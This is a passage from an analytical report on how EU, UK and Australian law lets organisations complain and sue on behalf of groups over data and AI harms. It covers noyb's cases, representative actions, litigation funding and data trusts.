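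The Belgian authority objected that noyb had chosen its targets and defined the grievances before anyone gave it a mandate. noyb had asked trainees and staff whether they would act as complainants, and this complainant was working with noyb at the time. The complainant was also outside the usual audience of a Dutch-language Belgian website. In the authority's view, a mandate should start with an aggrieved person who turns to an organisation. An organisation that starts from its own priorities needs Article 80(2), which neither Austria nor Belgium had adopted. The authority considered that noyb, by recruiting a complainant, had bypassed a choice that the GDPR leaves to national legislators.

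The Austrian authority disagreed. No other regulator had treated these complaints as abusive, and without Article 80(2) noyb could do little except look for infringements and then file complaints. Preparing cases in advance also had a practical reason, because a complainant needs screenshots and log files from the moment of the visit to prove what a cookie banner did, and an ordinary visitor does not keep them.

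The EDPB sided with Austria and told the Belgian authority to examine the complaint on its merits. Under EU case law, someone abuses a right if they meet a rule's formal conditions while defeating its purpose, and intend to gain an advantage by creating those conditions artificially. The EDPB found neither element. It considered it "obvious" that noyb had led an organised project, but the rules exist so that people can complain with expert help, as this complainant had. It declined to separate noyb's aims from the complainant's, since noyb was acting for that person. A regulator that alleges abuse must also prove it, and the Belgian authority had no concrete evidence that noyb was serving its own board or donors rather than the complainant. Nobody had shown that the complainant or noyb wanted to make money from the case.

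Business lawyers dislike the result. The Law Society of Ireland's *McCann FitzGerald warns on cookies ruling* (2026) quotes the law firm McCann FitzGerald as saying that the EDPB has set "a very high bar" for dismissing such complaints, and that any activist body could now copy the model at scale. The firm is probably right, although the board limited its ruling to this case, in which nobody had disputed that the mandate was valid.

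The Belgian point about Article 80(2) was good, but the board did not really answer it. It treated the right to complain and Article 80(1) as the provisions that mattered and did not address the choice given to legislators. Still, the Belgian approach would have stopped organisations from using Article 80(1) for harms that only an expert can detect, because the idea for a complaint would always have had to come from the affected person. Automated systems produce many such harms. Recruited complainants do, however, provide worryingly little accountability, because a volunteer who already shares noyb's goals is unlikely to restrain it.

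### Rules outside the GDPR

The UK kept the equivalent of Article 80(1) when it left the EU, so a non-profit can complain to the British data protection regulator on behalf of people who authorise it. The government considered allowing complaints without authorisation and decided against it in 2021. A British organisation therefore still needs authorisation to bring a formal data protection complaint on others' behalf, although it can bring an Online Safety Act super-complaint without it.

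Australia's Privacy Act has an opt-out system in which one affected person can complain to the privacy regulator for everyone in a similar position, without naming them or asking for their consent. Their complaints must raise a substantial common issue. The regulator can also award compensation, which European data protection authorities cannot. In 2021 it did so for people in immigration detention whose details the government had accidentally published online in 2014. The group had more than 9,000 members, but the award went to the roughly 1,300 who had sent in submissions or evidence. As in American class actions, people did not need to join the case, but most received no compensation.

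The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and other intermediaries, has applied in full since February 2024. Article 86 lets users of these services mandate a non-profit to exercise their rights, and platforms must give priority to complaints that these bodies submit through the platforms' internal complaint systems. A mandated body can also complain to the national regulator. These rules cover complaints by users of a service against its provider. If the buyer's AI agent had contacted the warehouse worker through an online marketplace, a consumer group could use this route to complain for her about how the marketplace had treated her, but not to complain about whoever ran the agent.

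Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of regulator that checks whether products comply with the law. The complainant does not have to be affected, and needs no mandate from the people who are. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its surveillance work. Unlike a GDPR complaint, a complaint under Article 85 does not give the complainant a right to a decision on her own case.

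Article 85 has applied since 2 August 2026 under the Act's general timetable, but some duties that people might complain about start later. One is the Article 26(11) duty to tell people when a high-risk AI system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. The EU's institutions provisionally agreed in May 2026 to set fixed starting dates for this duty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). Until the duty applies, a rejected loan applicant cannot use Article 85 to complain that a lender ignored it.

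### What noyb's complaints have achieved

noyb filed 21 complaints in 2025. noyb's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives 36 for the previous year. Over the same period its pending cases rose from almost 400 to 460. It also lists more than 50 cases as "closed, withdrawn or lost by authorities", so that figure is not a count of victories. These numbers do not add up in any obvious way, perhaps because noyb also counts appeals and lawsuits as cases. If 50 cases ended each year and noyb started no more, it would need about nine years to clear the 460.

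noyb attributes €2 billion in fines since 2018 to its legal work, though authorities have not yet collected many of them because of pending appeals. In *Data Protection Day* (2025), it calculates that European authorities imposed €4.29 billion in GDPR fines between 2018 and 2023, and that €1.69 billion of this, almost 40%, resulted from its litigation. That is a remarkable share for an organisation with 20 staff, but almost €1.6 billion of it came from two cases against Meta, in which the Irish regulator imposed the fines only after the EDPB had intervened.

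noyb calculated from EDPB statistics for 2018 to 2023 that an average of 1.3% of cases led to a fine. These cases include both complaints and investigations that the authorities opened themselves, so 1.3% is not the success rate of complaints, let alone of representative complaints. They presumably also include unfounded complaints and cases that were still open at the end of 2023. A case that ended in an order without a fine, as KSV1870's did, counts the same as one that achieved nothing.

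National rates ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia, but a country's rate is a poor guide to the sums involved. Ireland fined companies in only 0.26% of cases, yet its fines averaged about €476 million a year, far more than any other country's, because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters there. The 1.3% rate is mainly a reason for complainants to request an order that would be useful even without a fine.

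### Years of waiting

The Austrian authority is supposed to decide within six months. Its KSV1870 decision took longer, but was still quick compared with noyb's other cases.

| Case | Complaint filed | Latest step reported | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, use of data for advertising | May 2018 | January 2025: EU court confirms that the Irish regulator must investigate further | 6 years 8 months |
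| YouTube, incomplete access reply | January 2019 | August 2025: Austrian authority orders a full reply | 6 years 7 months |
| Vanity Fair's French website, cookies | December 2019 | November 2025: €750,000 fine for its publisher, Condé Nast | Almost 6 years |
| German news sites t-online.de and faz.net, tracking unless the reader pays | August 2021 | 2025: no decision, and the complainant sues both regulators | Almost 4 years |
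| VRT, cookie banner | August 2021 | 2026: EDPB sends the case back for a first look at the merits | More than 4½ years |
| KSV1870, credit score | August 2024 | September 2025: partial win | 13 months |

(noyb's announcement of the YouTube decision counted five and a half years, but its annual report dates the complaint to January 2019.)

In the t-online.de case, the authority of North Rhine-Westphalia issued a 12-page decision saying that it could not yet decide the case. Delays like these matter when the complaint is about software, because the regulator may end up ruling on a system that no longer exists. A company that updates its scoring model every few months will have replaced it many times in six years.

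Cross-border cases are slow partly because several authorities have to agree. The EDPB reports that authorities began 1,299 joint procedures for such cases in 2025, of which 572 led to final decisions. Limited funding is another explanation. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) announced that its budget would fall from €6.1 million in 2025 to €5.9 million in 2026, with staff unchanged at 51 full-time posts. *Data Protection Supervision 2025*, a note by the Austrian law firm E+H, reports that the authority's caseload is rising and that AI makes it easier for people to file legally argued complaints.

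noyb has complained to the European Commission that Austria underfunds its regulator. It doubts, however, that money is the main problem across Europe. The Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines, and noyb concludes that regulators lack the will to confront large companies. The Dutch figures support it only in part, because an authority can spend a larger budget on advice, inspections and orders that never lead to a fine. Both explanations could be true in different countries.

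### Changes to procedure and access rights

The EU has adopted a GDPR Procedural Regulation, which will apply from April 2027, to speed up cross-border cases. It normally limits investigations to 15 months, with extensions for complex cases. noyb had campaigned against the Commission's original proposal, which would largely have removed complainants from the procedure. Parliament and the member states restored some of complainants' basic rights, but noyb still doubts that the new rules will speed up cases and expects them to cause confusion.

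The Digital Omnibus's proposed limits on access requests are not yet law, so people and their representatives keep the existing right of access for now. The member states still have to negotiate with the Parliament. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Commission had proposed a narrower definition, which, according to noyb, would have shielded many data brokers and advertising companies from GDPR complaints.

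The Commission also wants to rewrite Article 22. According to the digital-rights network EDRi (2026), the proposal would replace the general ban on automated decisions with a conditional permission. A company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under that rule, Unsere Wasserkraft would not have needed the calculation about 18 employees to defend its refusal. KSV1870 would gain less from the change, because it had no contract with the man it scored.

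The limits on access requests could affect representatives more than individuals. EDRi warns that companies could also delay requests or charge for them. noyb often uses access requests to gather evidence before it complains, and a company that knows this could call the request abusive. The EDPB's ruling in the VRT case would not settle that argument, because it dealt with the right to complain. noyb might then have to win a dispute about the access request before it could complain about the algorithm.

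## Group actions in court

European data protection authorities cannot award compensation, so people who want it have to go to court. In a representative action, one organisation brings a case on behalf of a group. Since June 2023, the EU's Representative Actions Directive has required member states to allow such cases over breaches of consumer law, the GDPR and dozens of other laws. An approved organisation can ask for an injunction, which orders a company to stop a practice, or for redress, which gives people compensation or another remedy for their loss.

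### From approval to payment

noyb's case against the Austrian credit agency CRIF is one of the first under the Directive. According to noyb's *Secret scoring join CRIF class action now*, CRIF holds data on almost every adult in Austria and scores them for banks, phone companies and electricity suppliers. noyb says that CRIF has no financial information on about 90% of these people and bases their scores on age, gender and address. CRIF argues that it has a legitimate interest in keeping the database and that its scores do not decide who gets a contract.

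The privacy group noyb had to become a qualified entity, meaning an organisation that a member state has approved to bring group actions, before it could sue. To sue in other member states, an organisation must be non-profit, independent of companies and open about its funding, as Rijo explains in *Explaining qualified entity* (2026). It also needs at least 12 months of public work on consumer protection. noyb obtained approval in Austria and Ireland in December 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Privacy Watchdog Noyb Primed to Pursue US-Style Class Actions* (2024). By October 2026 the European Commission listed 88 organisations that could sue across borders.

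The organisation then has to define the group, and the court decides whether the case is admissible. In damages cases, judges usually consider whether the members' claims are similar enough to decide together. noyb expects several courts to consider whether its damages action against CRIF is admissible before any of them considers whether CRIF owes people money.

An injunction requires less proof than damages, because the organisation does not have to show that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. To win damages, it has to connect the breach to a loss. *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* reports that noyb collected more than 28,000 CRIF scores and planned to have a professor of financial mathematics compare them with people's real finances. A poor match would be good evidence that the scores are unreliable, although people who volunteer their scores may have had more trouble with them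 than most. The Directive lets a court order the company to hand over evidence once the organisation has produced what it reasonably can.

noyb filed for an injunction in June 2026. The filing also stops the time limit on consumers' damages claims from running out. The damages action is separate, and each person has to register for it. noyb expects about €500 per person if it wins, minus a €39 fee, and will bear the costs if it loses.

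The injunction case had not reached its first hearing by 1 September 2026, but Austria's Supreme Court had already ruled against CRIF in other people's lawsuits. noyb's *Oberster Gerichtshof* reports that the court found CRIF broke the GDPR by collecting data from address publishers, because companies may not freely reuse marketing data for credit scoring. noyb had complained to the Austrian regulator about this trade in March 2021 and won there and on appeal, but says the companies refused to comply. It has since also announced an injunction suit against SCHUFA in Germany.

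If a damages action succeeds in Germany, a court-appointed administrator checks each registered person's claim and pays it from a fund that the company has to fill. The Directive lets member states set deadlines for collecting payments and decide what happens to unclaimed money.

### Why an injunction protects more people

A company normally runs one scoring system for everyone, so an order to change it helps even people who have never heard of the case, but compensation has to go to particular people. Suppose CRIF's database covers seven million people and 100,000 of them register for the action. An injunction would protect all seven million, but damages would reach only 1.4% of them. CRIF would pay €50 million at €500 per person, compared with €3.5 billion if everyone were included.

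In case C-319/20 (2022), a German consumer organisation had sued Meta, without a mandate from any user, over Facebook apps that obtained users' data. The EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR allows national laws to permit such cases. The organisation did not have to identify a person whose rights Meta had violated, as long as the practice could affect identifiable people. It did not seek compensation, and Article 80(2) of the GDPR, which covers action without a mandate, does not include the right to compensation.

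Capellà i Ricart (2025), in *Fundamental Rights' Protection in the Digital Environment*, argues that lawmakers should pay more attention to stopping illegal practices. She wants public bodies to take the lead, because they can obtain information that private organisations cannot and can act for victims who are hard to identify. Since May 2025, for example, French public prosecutors have been able to bring a group action to stop a breach.

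Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the laws that the Directive covers. If a lender used a credit-scoring system without the human oversight that the Act requires, a qualified entity could ask a court to stop the practice and would not have to prove that any borrower had lost money. Unlike a complaint under Article 85, this action would lead to a court decision on the entity's own case.

Like Article 85, Article 110 has applied since August 2026, earlier than many of the duties it could enforce. It covers only harm to consumers, and the AI Act contains no right to compensation, so an organisation seeking damages must rely on other law. The law firm Simmons & Simmons nevertheless expects more group claims over AI in its guide for companies, *AI x Dispute Resolution* (2026). One flaw in a model can affect very many people in the same way, and the system's logs and training data may be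 evidence of it. But the company holds that evidence, so these claims will depend heavily on how readily courts order disclosure.

### Who is included in four countries

The Directive lets each member state choose between opt-in and opt-out for its own residents. People who live elsewhere must always opt in. The Directive does not apply to the UK, which has its own rules.

| Country | Who a damages case over personal data covers | Main obstacle |
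|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Residents in the described group who do not opt out | Showing enough support within the group |
| Germany | Consumers who sign a register | Showing that their claims are similar |
| France | Consumers who join after the court has found the company liable | Getting people to come forward |
| UK | In practice, people who join | Showing that everyone has the "same interest" |

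Courts disagree over whether people's privacy harms are similar enough to judge as a group. In April 2026 a Berlin appeal court dismissed a damages action against the social network X because it thought users' non-material losses, such as distress, differed too much. The claimant could still appeal. The law firm Gibson Dunn, which defends companies, wrote that the ruling makes such actions "materially harder" (*German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR*, 2026). In a case against TikTok, however, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that a group action can in principle include non-material privacy harm, according to the law firm CMS.

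How easily a court can handle claims as a group depends largely on what counts as the harm. If the harm is anxiety, the court may have to ask each person how anxious she was, but if it is the loss of control over data, everyone whose data the company took has lost something similar. Dutch law also lets a court sort people into categories by how serious their loss was.

English law has no such solution for data claims. *Lloyd v Google* concerned millions of iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without consent. For them all to have the "same interest", the claim had to rest on harm that every user had suffered. Turner, a barrister, explains that the Supreme Court therefore pictured a user who had visited a single relevant website once and received no targeted advertising. That user's loss was trivial, so the claim could not proceed for anyone. The Court of Appeal reasoned similarly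 in *Prismall v Google*, which concerned the medical records of 1.6 million patients. Some patients had posted about their health on social media, so the group had no shared expectation of privacy.

Competition law is the exception, because a British tribunal can award a total sum to an opt-out group without proof of each person's loss. For data claims, Turner suggests training an AI classifier on a hand-scored sample to score how badly the misuse affected each claimant. This might help a court divide a group into categories, but it would only predict that someone probably suffered, and the Supreme Court's objection in *Lloyd* was partly about proof. Clifford Chance's *Lessons from 2025* (2026) reports that English and Dutch courts have recently accepted a wider range of privacy claims. In England, this mainly helps people who have joined a case.

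### Six years without a ruling on the merits

The Dutch case against Oracle and Salesforce is the largest test of opt-out group actions for privacy claims. The Privacy Collective, a Dutch foundation, sued both companies in August 2020 over cookies that track people for advertising, according to DutchNews.nl's *Consumer privacy group files privacy breach court case against Oracle and Salesforce* (2020). The foundation claims €5 billion from each company on behalf of ten million internet users, or €500 per user. Oracle denied any direct role in the advertising auctions at issue and called the case a "shake-down", according to ITPro's *Oracle hits back at "meritless" GDPR lawsuit*.

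The courts have spent the six years since then considering whether the foundation may represent these ten million people. Its 75,000 supporters, 0.75% of that number, had clicked a thumbs-up on its website. In December 2021 an Amsterdam court found the foundation unrepresentative and noted that nobody had shown that the supporters were themselves affected, according to Telecompaper's *Amsterdam court rejects class-action privacy suit against Oracle, Salesforce* (2021). An appeal court let the case continue in 2024 because it was satisfied that a "not insignificant" number of people supported it.

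In July 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court set that judgment aside because the appeal court had applied too low a standard. Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026) explains that the foundation needs the support of a "sufficiently large" part of the group. It does not need formal members or registrations, and backing from other organisations counts, but a court must be able to tell whether the people who clicked belong to the group. The Hague Court of Appeal must now reconsider the question. If the foundation meets the requirement, the case returns to the Amsterdam court where it began.

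The foundation could still lose the right to claim damages for people who never joined. Article 80(1) of the GDPR refers to organisations with a mandate, and a Rotterdam court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether this rules out such opt-out claims. The case, C-523/25, concerns Amazon and was still pending in August 2026. If the Court rules them out, the Dutch system would have little advantage over the German one for privacy claims.

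The support test also conflicts with the purpose of opt-out, which is to include people who have done nothing. A representative of an inferred group would struggle to meet the test, because people who do not know that an algorithm has grouped them will not click to show support. The court's willingness to count support from other organisations may be the most useful part of the judgment for such groups.

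### Actions against Microsoft and Meta

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, has brought a case in Ireland over Microsoft's online advertising auctions. *Europe's privacy groups take on Big Tech* (2025) listed the case as filed by July 2025.

Consumer groups have had less success in stopping Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. In May 2025, shortly before the training was due to start, the consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked a court in Cologne for an interim injunction. After a summary review, the court refused, finding that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig rejected a similar request from SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because it saw no urgency. These were emergency proceedings, so neither court made a final ruling on whether the training was lawful. Timing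 is especially important in such cases because a company cannot easily remove someone's posts from a model already trained on them.

### People whom all three laws may miss

The legal scholar Liubomir Nikiforov argues that the three EU laws leave a gap in protection for inferred groups. The GDPR gives remedies to data subjects and the Directive gives them to consumers, but a person harmed by an algorithm may be neither. The AI Act refers repeatedly to risks for "groups of persons" but doesn't give those groups a way to sue.

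Suppose a lender's model uses anonymous repayment statistics to mark one district as risky. The lender rejects some applicants because they live there. It also stops sending the whole district leaflets about its cheapest loan.

| Resident | GDPR | Representative Actions Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Woman refused a personal loan | Covered | Covered |
| Self-employed plumber refused a loan for his van | Covered | Not covered, because he was not acting as a consumer |
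| Woman who never got the leaflet | Not covered, because the lender used no data about her | Covered if the lender broke a law on the Directive's list |
| Plumber who never got the leaflet | Not covered | Not covered |

Only the second plumber falls entirely outside both laws. The first can still mandate an organisation to represent him under the GDPR, because the lender applied the district's rating to him personally. Nikiforov accepts that the GDPR applies again at that point, but objects that a court would then see a series of separate refusals and lose sight of how the lender treated the district. His objection is fair for damages claims, but much less so for injunctions. If a qualified entity got the model banned on behalf of the first woman, all four residents would probably benefit.

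Better court procedure would not help where the conduct is legal. In this example, leaving a district out of a leaflet campaign may be legal unless it amounts to discrimination. Nikiforov acknowledges that where no personal data are involved, the first obstacle may be that nobody has broken data protection law.

The law firm AWO's analysis of UK law reaches a similar conclusion. Besides the train fares, it covered a police force that uses old crime data to plan patrols, which leads to more stop and search in neighbourhoods that are already over-policed. In its other scenario, a social media company wrongly removes posts, so people who want to read LGBTQ+ or non-English content have less of it available. Tennison reports that AWO found the law gave less protection to people who were not data subjects, and had gaps where harm was indirect and spread over many people. The scenarios were hypothetical,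 so they show where the law is weak but not how often such harm occurs.

Nikiforov's most useful proposal for the plumbers is to let unions, civil rights organisations and similar bodies sue on behalf of groups that are not consumers. He would also add a right of representation to the AI Act, at least for injunctions, and give priority to Article 85 complaints from bodies that defend groups. For damages, he recommends opt-out actions and the Dutch system of categories. He also wants courts to accept anonymous online support as proof that an organisation is representative, but the Dutch Supreme Court has since refused to do so. Opt-out actions would help the woman who was refused a loan far more than the residents who missed the leaflet, because a court would still have trouble working out which residents would have taken the cheaper loan and what they lost.

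### Who pays for the cases

Sharing the cost of a case makes small claims worth pursuing, but someone has to pay the lawyers for years before any money comes in. noyb relies mainly on its members and donors. Innsworth, a commercial litigation funder, pays for The Privacy Collective's case in return for a share of any winnings.

A funder's expected return is the chance of winning times the total award times the funder's share. A hypothetical case might involve ten million people with €500 at stake each, a 20% chance of success and costs of €10 million. If the case covers everyone by default, the award would be €5 billion, and a funder with a 10% share could expect €100 million. If people must opt in and only 1% do, the award falls to €50 million and the expected return to €1 million, a tenth of the costs. An injunction brings the funder nothing. Commercial funding therefore favours large opt-out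 damages cases, even where an injunction would do more good.

The Directive bans a defendant's competitors from funding a case against it and lets courts examine where the money comes from. Germany rules out deals that promise a funder more than 10% of what the defendant has to pay. Ireland prohibits third-party funding, so the Irish Council for Civil Liberties has to pay for its Microsoft case another way.

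In *From Individual Rights to Industrial Litigation*, Leiser makes the fullest argument that group actions have become an industry. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, which published the paper, is part of the law firm Hunton and is funded by the firm and more than 85 member companies. Leiser argues that organisations choose to sue in countries with opt-out actions, available funding and generous courts. He says they can sue over a practice even after a regulator has accepted it, so a company never knows when a dispute is over. He also argues that AI tools will make it even cheaper to find possible breaches and draft claims. He calls for clearer rules on harm, more transparent funding and better coordination between courts and regulators, rather than the abolition of group actions.

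Leiser's figures are less dramatic than his title. The Netherlands recorded 89 collective actions of all kinds from 2020 to 2023, and a count of its register in July 2023 found nine about privacy. Houthoff reports that privacy cases have risen sharply in recent years. But the increase does not show that the cases are unfounded, and Leiser has no figures on how many were.

Dutch courts seem to share some of his worries. He describes a January 2026 decision in which an Amsterdam court refused to admit an action against X over tens of thousands of apps, partly because quick online sign-ups did not prove real support. (The footnote for this decision describes a criminal fraud conviction, so at least the reference is wrong.) In May 2026, after learning that one funding arrangement covered SOMI's separate case against X and its other actions, the same court asked SOMI how much control it had over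 the litigation. The court was right to ask, because a funder with several cases might want to settle one cheaply to pay for another.

In *Towards Collective Redress for Data Harms under the GDPR*, Episcopo, van Duin and Jonkers argue that some technology companies break data protection law as part of their business model, and that without group damages these violations largely go uncompensated. Each unlawful addition to a company's data also improves its guesses about other people, so an individual claim captures only part of the harm. They think existing law already permits opt-out damages, the question now before the Court of Justice in the Amazon case. All three work at the University of Amsterdam. They thank the lawyer Christiaan Alberdingk Thijm for comments on a draft. According to Computable, he publicly welcomed the 2024 ruling in favour of The Privacy Collective.

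The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Episcopo and colleagues argue persuasively that a company which profits from breaking the law should not keep the money merely because each victim lost little. Leiser's stronger point is about who controls the case, and stricter disclosure of funding would address much of that concern without taking compensation away from anyone.

### How much money reaches people

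Most of the evidence on payments comes from outside data protection. Neither the CRIF project nor the case against Oracle and Salesforce has yet led to any payments.

Volkswagen's emissions scandal gives a rough idea of what large European settlements achieve. In the United States, owners of about 500,000 cars got a settlement worth $14.7 billion within nine months. In Europe, the scandal affected more than 8.5 million people. Settlements in Germany in 2020 and the UK in 2022 totaled about €1 billion, with individual payments of roughly €1,350 to €6,257. If nobody received less than €1,350, these two settlements reached at most about 740,000 people, or 9% of those affected. Drivers in other countries brought their own cases, so the share across Europe may be higher.

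American opt-out cases include far more people from the start, but most of them never file a claim when a settlement requires one. In a 2019 study of 149 consumer class actions, the FTC found a median claims rate of 9% in such settlements. The average weighted by the number of people notified was 4%, because the largest cases had the lowest rates. Paying people directly would avoid claim forms, but this would be hard for Oracle and Salesforce, which may know a user only by a browser cookie.

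## Data trusts and other bodies that manage data for their members

In a data trust, trustees would manage data, or legal rights over data, for the people who contributed them. The trustees would set conditions before a company gets the data, whereas complaints and lawsuits usually start after the company has used it. Researchers and governments have been interested in the idea for about ten years, but working data trusts in the strict legal sense are very hard to find. Data cooperatives and commercial intermediaries do some of the same work and are more common.

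### How a data trust would work

Suppose 50,000 people with diabetes want medical researchers to use their glucose readings but do not want insurers to see them. They set up a trust whose terms state both aims. Each member either gives the trust a copy of her readings or authorises the trustees to exercise her rights over readings held elsewhere. When a company asks for the readings, the trustees negotiate how it may use them, what it will pay and how it will protect them. They then check that the company keeps its promises, for example through audits. If it passes readings to an insurer, the trustees cut off its access, demand deletion and, if necessary, sue.

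*Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), by the legal scholar Delacroix and the computer scientist Lawrence, makes the best-known argument for such trusts. They emphasize trustees' duties to the members, who are the trust's beneficiaries. A trustee owes them undivided loyalty. She may take a fee, but she must not otherwise profit from the trust or let her own interests conflict with theirs. An ordinary duty of care would only require her to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. If members sue, she has to show that she promoted their interests, and a court can enforce the trust.

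| Arrangement | Who decides how others use the data | What it owes the people concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a company | Mostly the company, which writes the terms | What the contract promises |
| Data cooperative | The members, often by voting | What its own rules and cooperative law require |
| Commercial intermediary | The people and companies that share data through it | Mainly neutrality and openness |
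| Data trust | The trustees, within the trust's terms | Undivided loyalty |

A neutral intermediary treats both sides fairly, whereas a trustee acts in the members' interest. EU law narrows this difference a little by requiring intermediaries that help individuals exercise their data rights to act in those individuals' best interest. A trust can also resemble a cooperative if its terms require the trustees to consult the members.

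### The argument for competing trusts

Delacroix and Lawrence argue that each thing a person discloses may be trivial, and each decision based on it too small to contest, but together they can shape her life. The law gives everyone the same protection, although people differ in how much risk they accept and what they want their data to achieve. They therefore want many trusts with different aims. One might give data freely to medical research, another might seek the highest price, and a third might share as little as possible. A member could switch trusts when her views changed. On a social network, she would only have to state which trust she belonged to, because its trustees would already have negotiated the terms.

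They list four conditions for this to work: new trusts must be easy to set up, data must be secure, and members must be able to move their data between systems and have it erased. Public authorities would still set limits and might, for instance, require every trust to share certain health data.

The American legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed instead that companies holding people's data accept some fiduciary duties themselves. Delacroix and Lawrence object that a company cannot be loyal to its users while it makes money for shareholders from those users' data. They compare it to a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes. The objection is convincing for companies whose income depends on data. But Balkin's approach would protect customers who never join anything, while a trust protects only those who choose one. Choosing also takes some work, and someone who doesn't read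 privacy notices may not compare the terms of five trusts either.

### Bargaining with an AI developer

A trust's power depends on what the other side would do without it. Suppose a developer wants the diabetes trust's readings to train a model that warns of dangerous drops in blood sugar. The model would be worth €2 million to the developer, before the cost of the data. A sensor manufacturer offers similar readings from its own customers for €300,000, but without records of meals, which would reduce the model's value to €1.8 million. The developer would be left with €1.5 million if it bought from the manufacturer, so it will give up at most €500,000 to deal with the trust:

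most it will give up = value with the trust's data − (value with the alternative − price of the alternative)

The trust's conditions use up part of this amount. If audits and the ban on sharing with insurers cost the developer €200,000, the trust can charge no more than €300,000, or €6 per member. The table repeats the calculation for other alternatives. (All the figures are illustrative.)

| Developer's best alternative | Most it will give up | Highest price after €200,000 of conditions | Per member |
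|---|---|---|---|
| None | €2 million | €1.8 million | €36 |
| Poorer data for €300,000 | €500,000 | €300,000 | €6 |
| Equally good data for €300,000 | €300,000 | €100,000 | €2 |
| Equally good data for free | €0 | No deal | – |

In the last case, the trust cannot get its conditions accepted. It could try to make the alternative worse by helping members who use the manufacturer's sensors object to the sale of their readings. That might work if the manufacturer had 60,000 customers and most of them belonged to the trust, but if it had two million, the trust's 50,000 members would be at most 2.5% of them. A trust for people with a rare disease may therefore have real power, while a trust for ordinary social media users probably won't unless it becomes very large.

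The trust's position also weakens once the developer has trained its model. Trustees can stop supplying new readings, but withdrawing the old ones does not remove what the model has learned from them. They would do better to release the readings in stages, or to keep them on a server where the developer can train its model but cannot copy them.

A change in EU law could weaken the trust further. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported in October that member states seemed likely to support what critics call a blanket permission for AI training. According to White, the position the member states agreed later that month clarifies the legal ground for using personal data in training and calls for safeguards. Developers will offer a trust less for its members' consent if it becomes easier to train on personal data without that consent.

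### Whether a trustee can hold someone's data rights

Lawyers have disagreed about whether data can go into a trust. A 2019 legal report for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, concluded that they cannot, because data are not property in the sense trust law requires. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trustees hold rights, whether or not the data are property. For example, a solicitor who looks after clients' money holds on trust for them a right to payment from the bank. English law even allows a trust over some rights that their owner cannot transfer. Delacroix and Lawrence's argument seems the better one, although the cases behind it concern bank accounts and commercial contracts, not personal data.

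A trustee may not be able to exercise members' data rights for them. Article 80(1) of the GDPR, under which noyb brings complaints for people, does not mention the rights to access, move or erase data. Delacroix and Lawrence concluded in 2019 that people could not mandate anyone else to exercise these three rights, and called for legislation to allow it. Organisations such as noyb already help people make access requests, and some American laws let an authorised agent send requests for a consumer.

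The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 states that GDPR rights are personal and that people cannot waive them. A member of the diabetes trust could therefore still exercise her own rights after joining. This protects her from bad trustees but also weakens the trust, because the developer could offer individual members €10 each for their readings, and the trustees could not promise any buyer exclusive access.

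The rights vary in strength. The right to move data applies only to data that a person has provided, actively or by using a service, and only if the company relies on consent or a contract to process it. It does not cover data that the company works out, such as a credit score. The right of access is broader, but a company has a month to respond, whereas Delacroix and Lawrence imagine trusts retrieving data within milliseconds.

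Some data concern several people. A member's genome reveals something about her brother, and a smart speaker records everyone in the room. If a member leaves the trust, the trustees have to decide which data go with her. Delacroix and Lawrence let each trust set its own rules for this, and suggest that a family might hold genetic data in a trust for children or other relatives.

### The British pilots

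Two British programmes tested "data trusts" but defined the term differently. The Open Data Institute (ODI) defined a data trust as a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data. In 2018 it joined a government office and the public funding agency Innovate UK to assess the idea. Three pilots ran until the end of March 2019, according to DataIQ's *ODI study reveals huge appetite for data trusts*. They looked at illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich, a London borough.

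The pilots examined how organisations could share data while keeping people's trust, but they did not create legal trusts in which members of the public pooled their rights. The ODI thought the approach could be useful where the parties had conflicting interests, as in the wildlife pilot. UKAuthority's *ODI says data trust pilots highlight potential* reports that Jeni Tennison, then the ODI's chief executive, called for funding to take such pilots into a next phase. It is unclear whether the wildlife project received that funding.

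The Data Trusts Initiative, based at the University of Cambridge, used a definition closer to that of Delacroix and Lawrence, who were both involved in it. Its *DTI response to DGA consultation* (2021) describes people pooling their data rights in an organisation whose trustees make decisions for them. A donation from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the work, according to ML@CL's *Data Trusts Initiative*.

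In March 2022 the Initiative announced two pilots, according to Gardner (2022). One was in Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, and the other was attached to Born in Scotland, a research project on pregnancy and child development. In 2023, the Brixham project was still working to give residents a say in how others used their data, and the Scottish one was building infrastructure around a pilot study of births. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023) also mentions a General Practice Data Trust.

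The University of Warwick's *About the Project* explains that the Scottish team compared a trust with the usual ways of running health research, such as through a university, a charity or a body created by statute. In July 2023, 16 months after the launch, the project was still studying how the trust model might work in health research, judging by a piece listed in the university's *Research Outputs*. Neither pilot is known to have negotiated terms with a company. The pilots may have continued without publicity, or produced useful research without becoming trusts.

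### Cooperatives and registered intermediaries

Other kinds of organisation have made more progress. The Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) refers to research on more than 100 initiatives that give people more say over data. Some, such as the health-data cooperative Salus Coop, let members make decisions together, while others let each person decide who sees their data or delegate those decisions. The report's three case studies were MIDATA, a Swiss health-data cooperative; Open Humans, through which people share personal data for research; and Driver's Seat, a cooperative owned by drivers.

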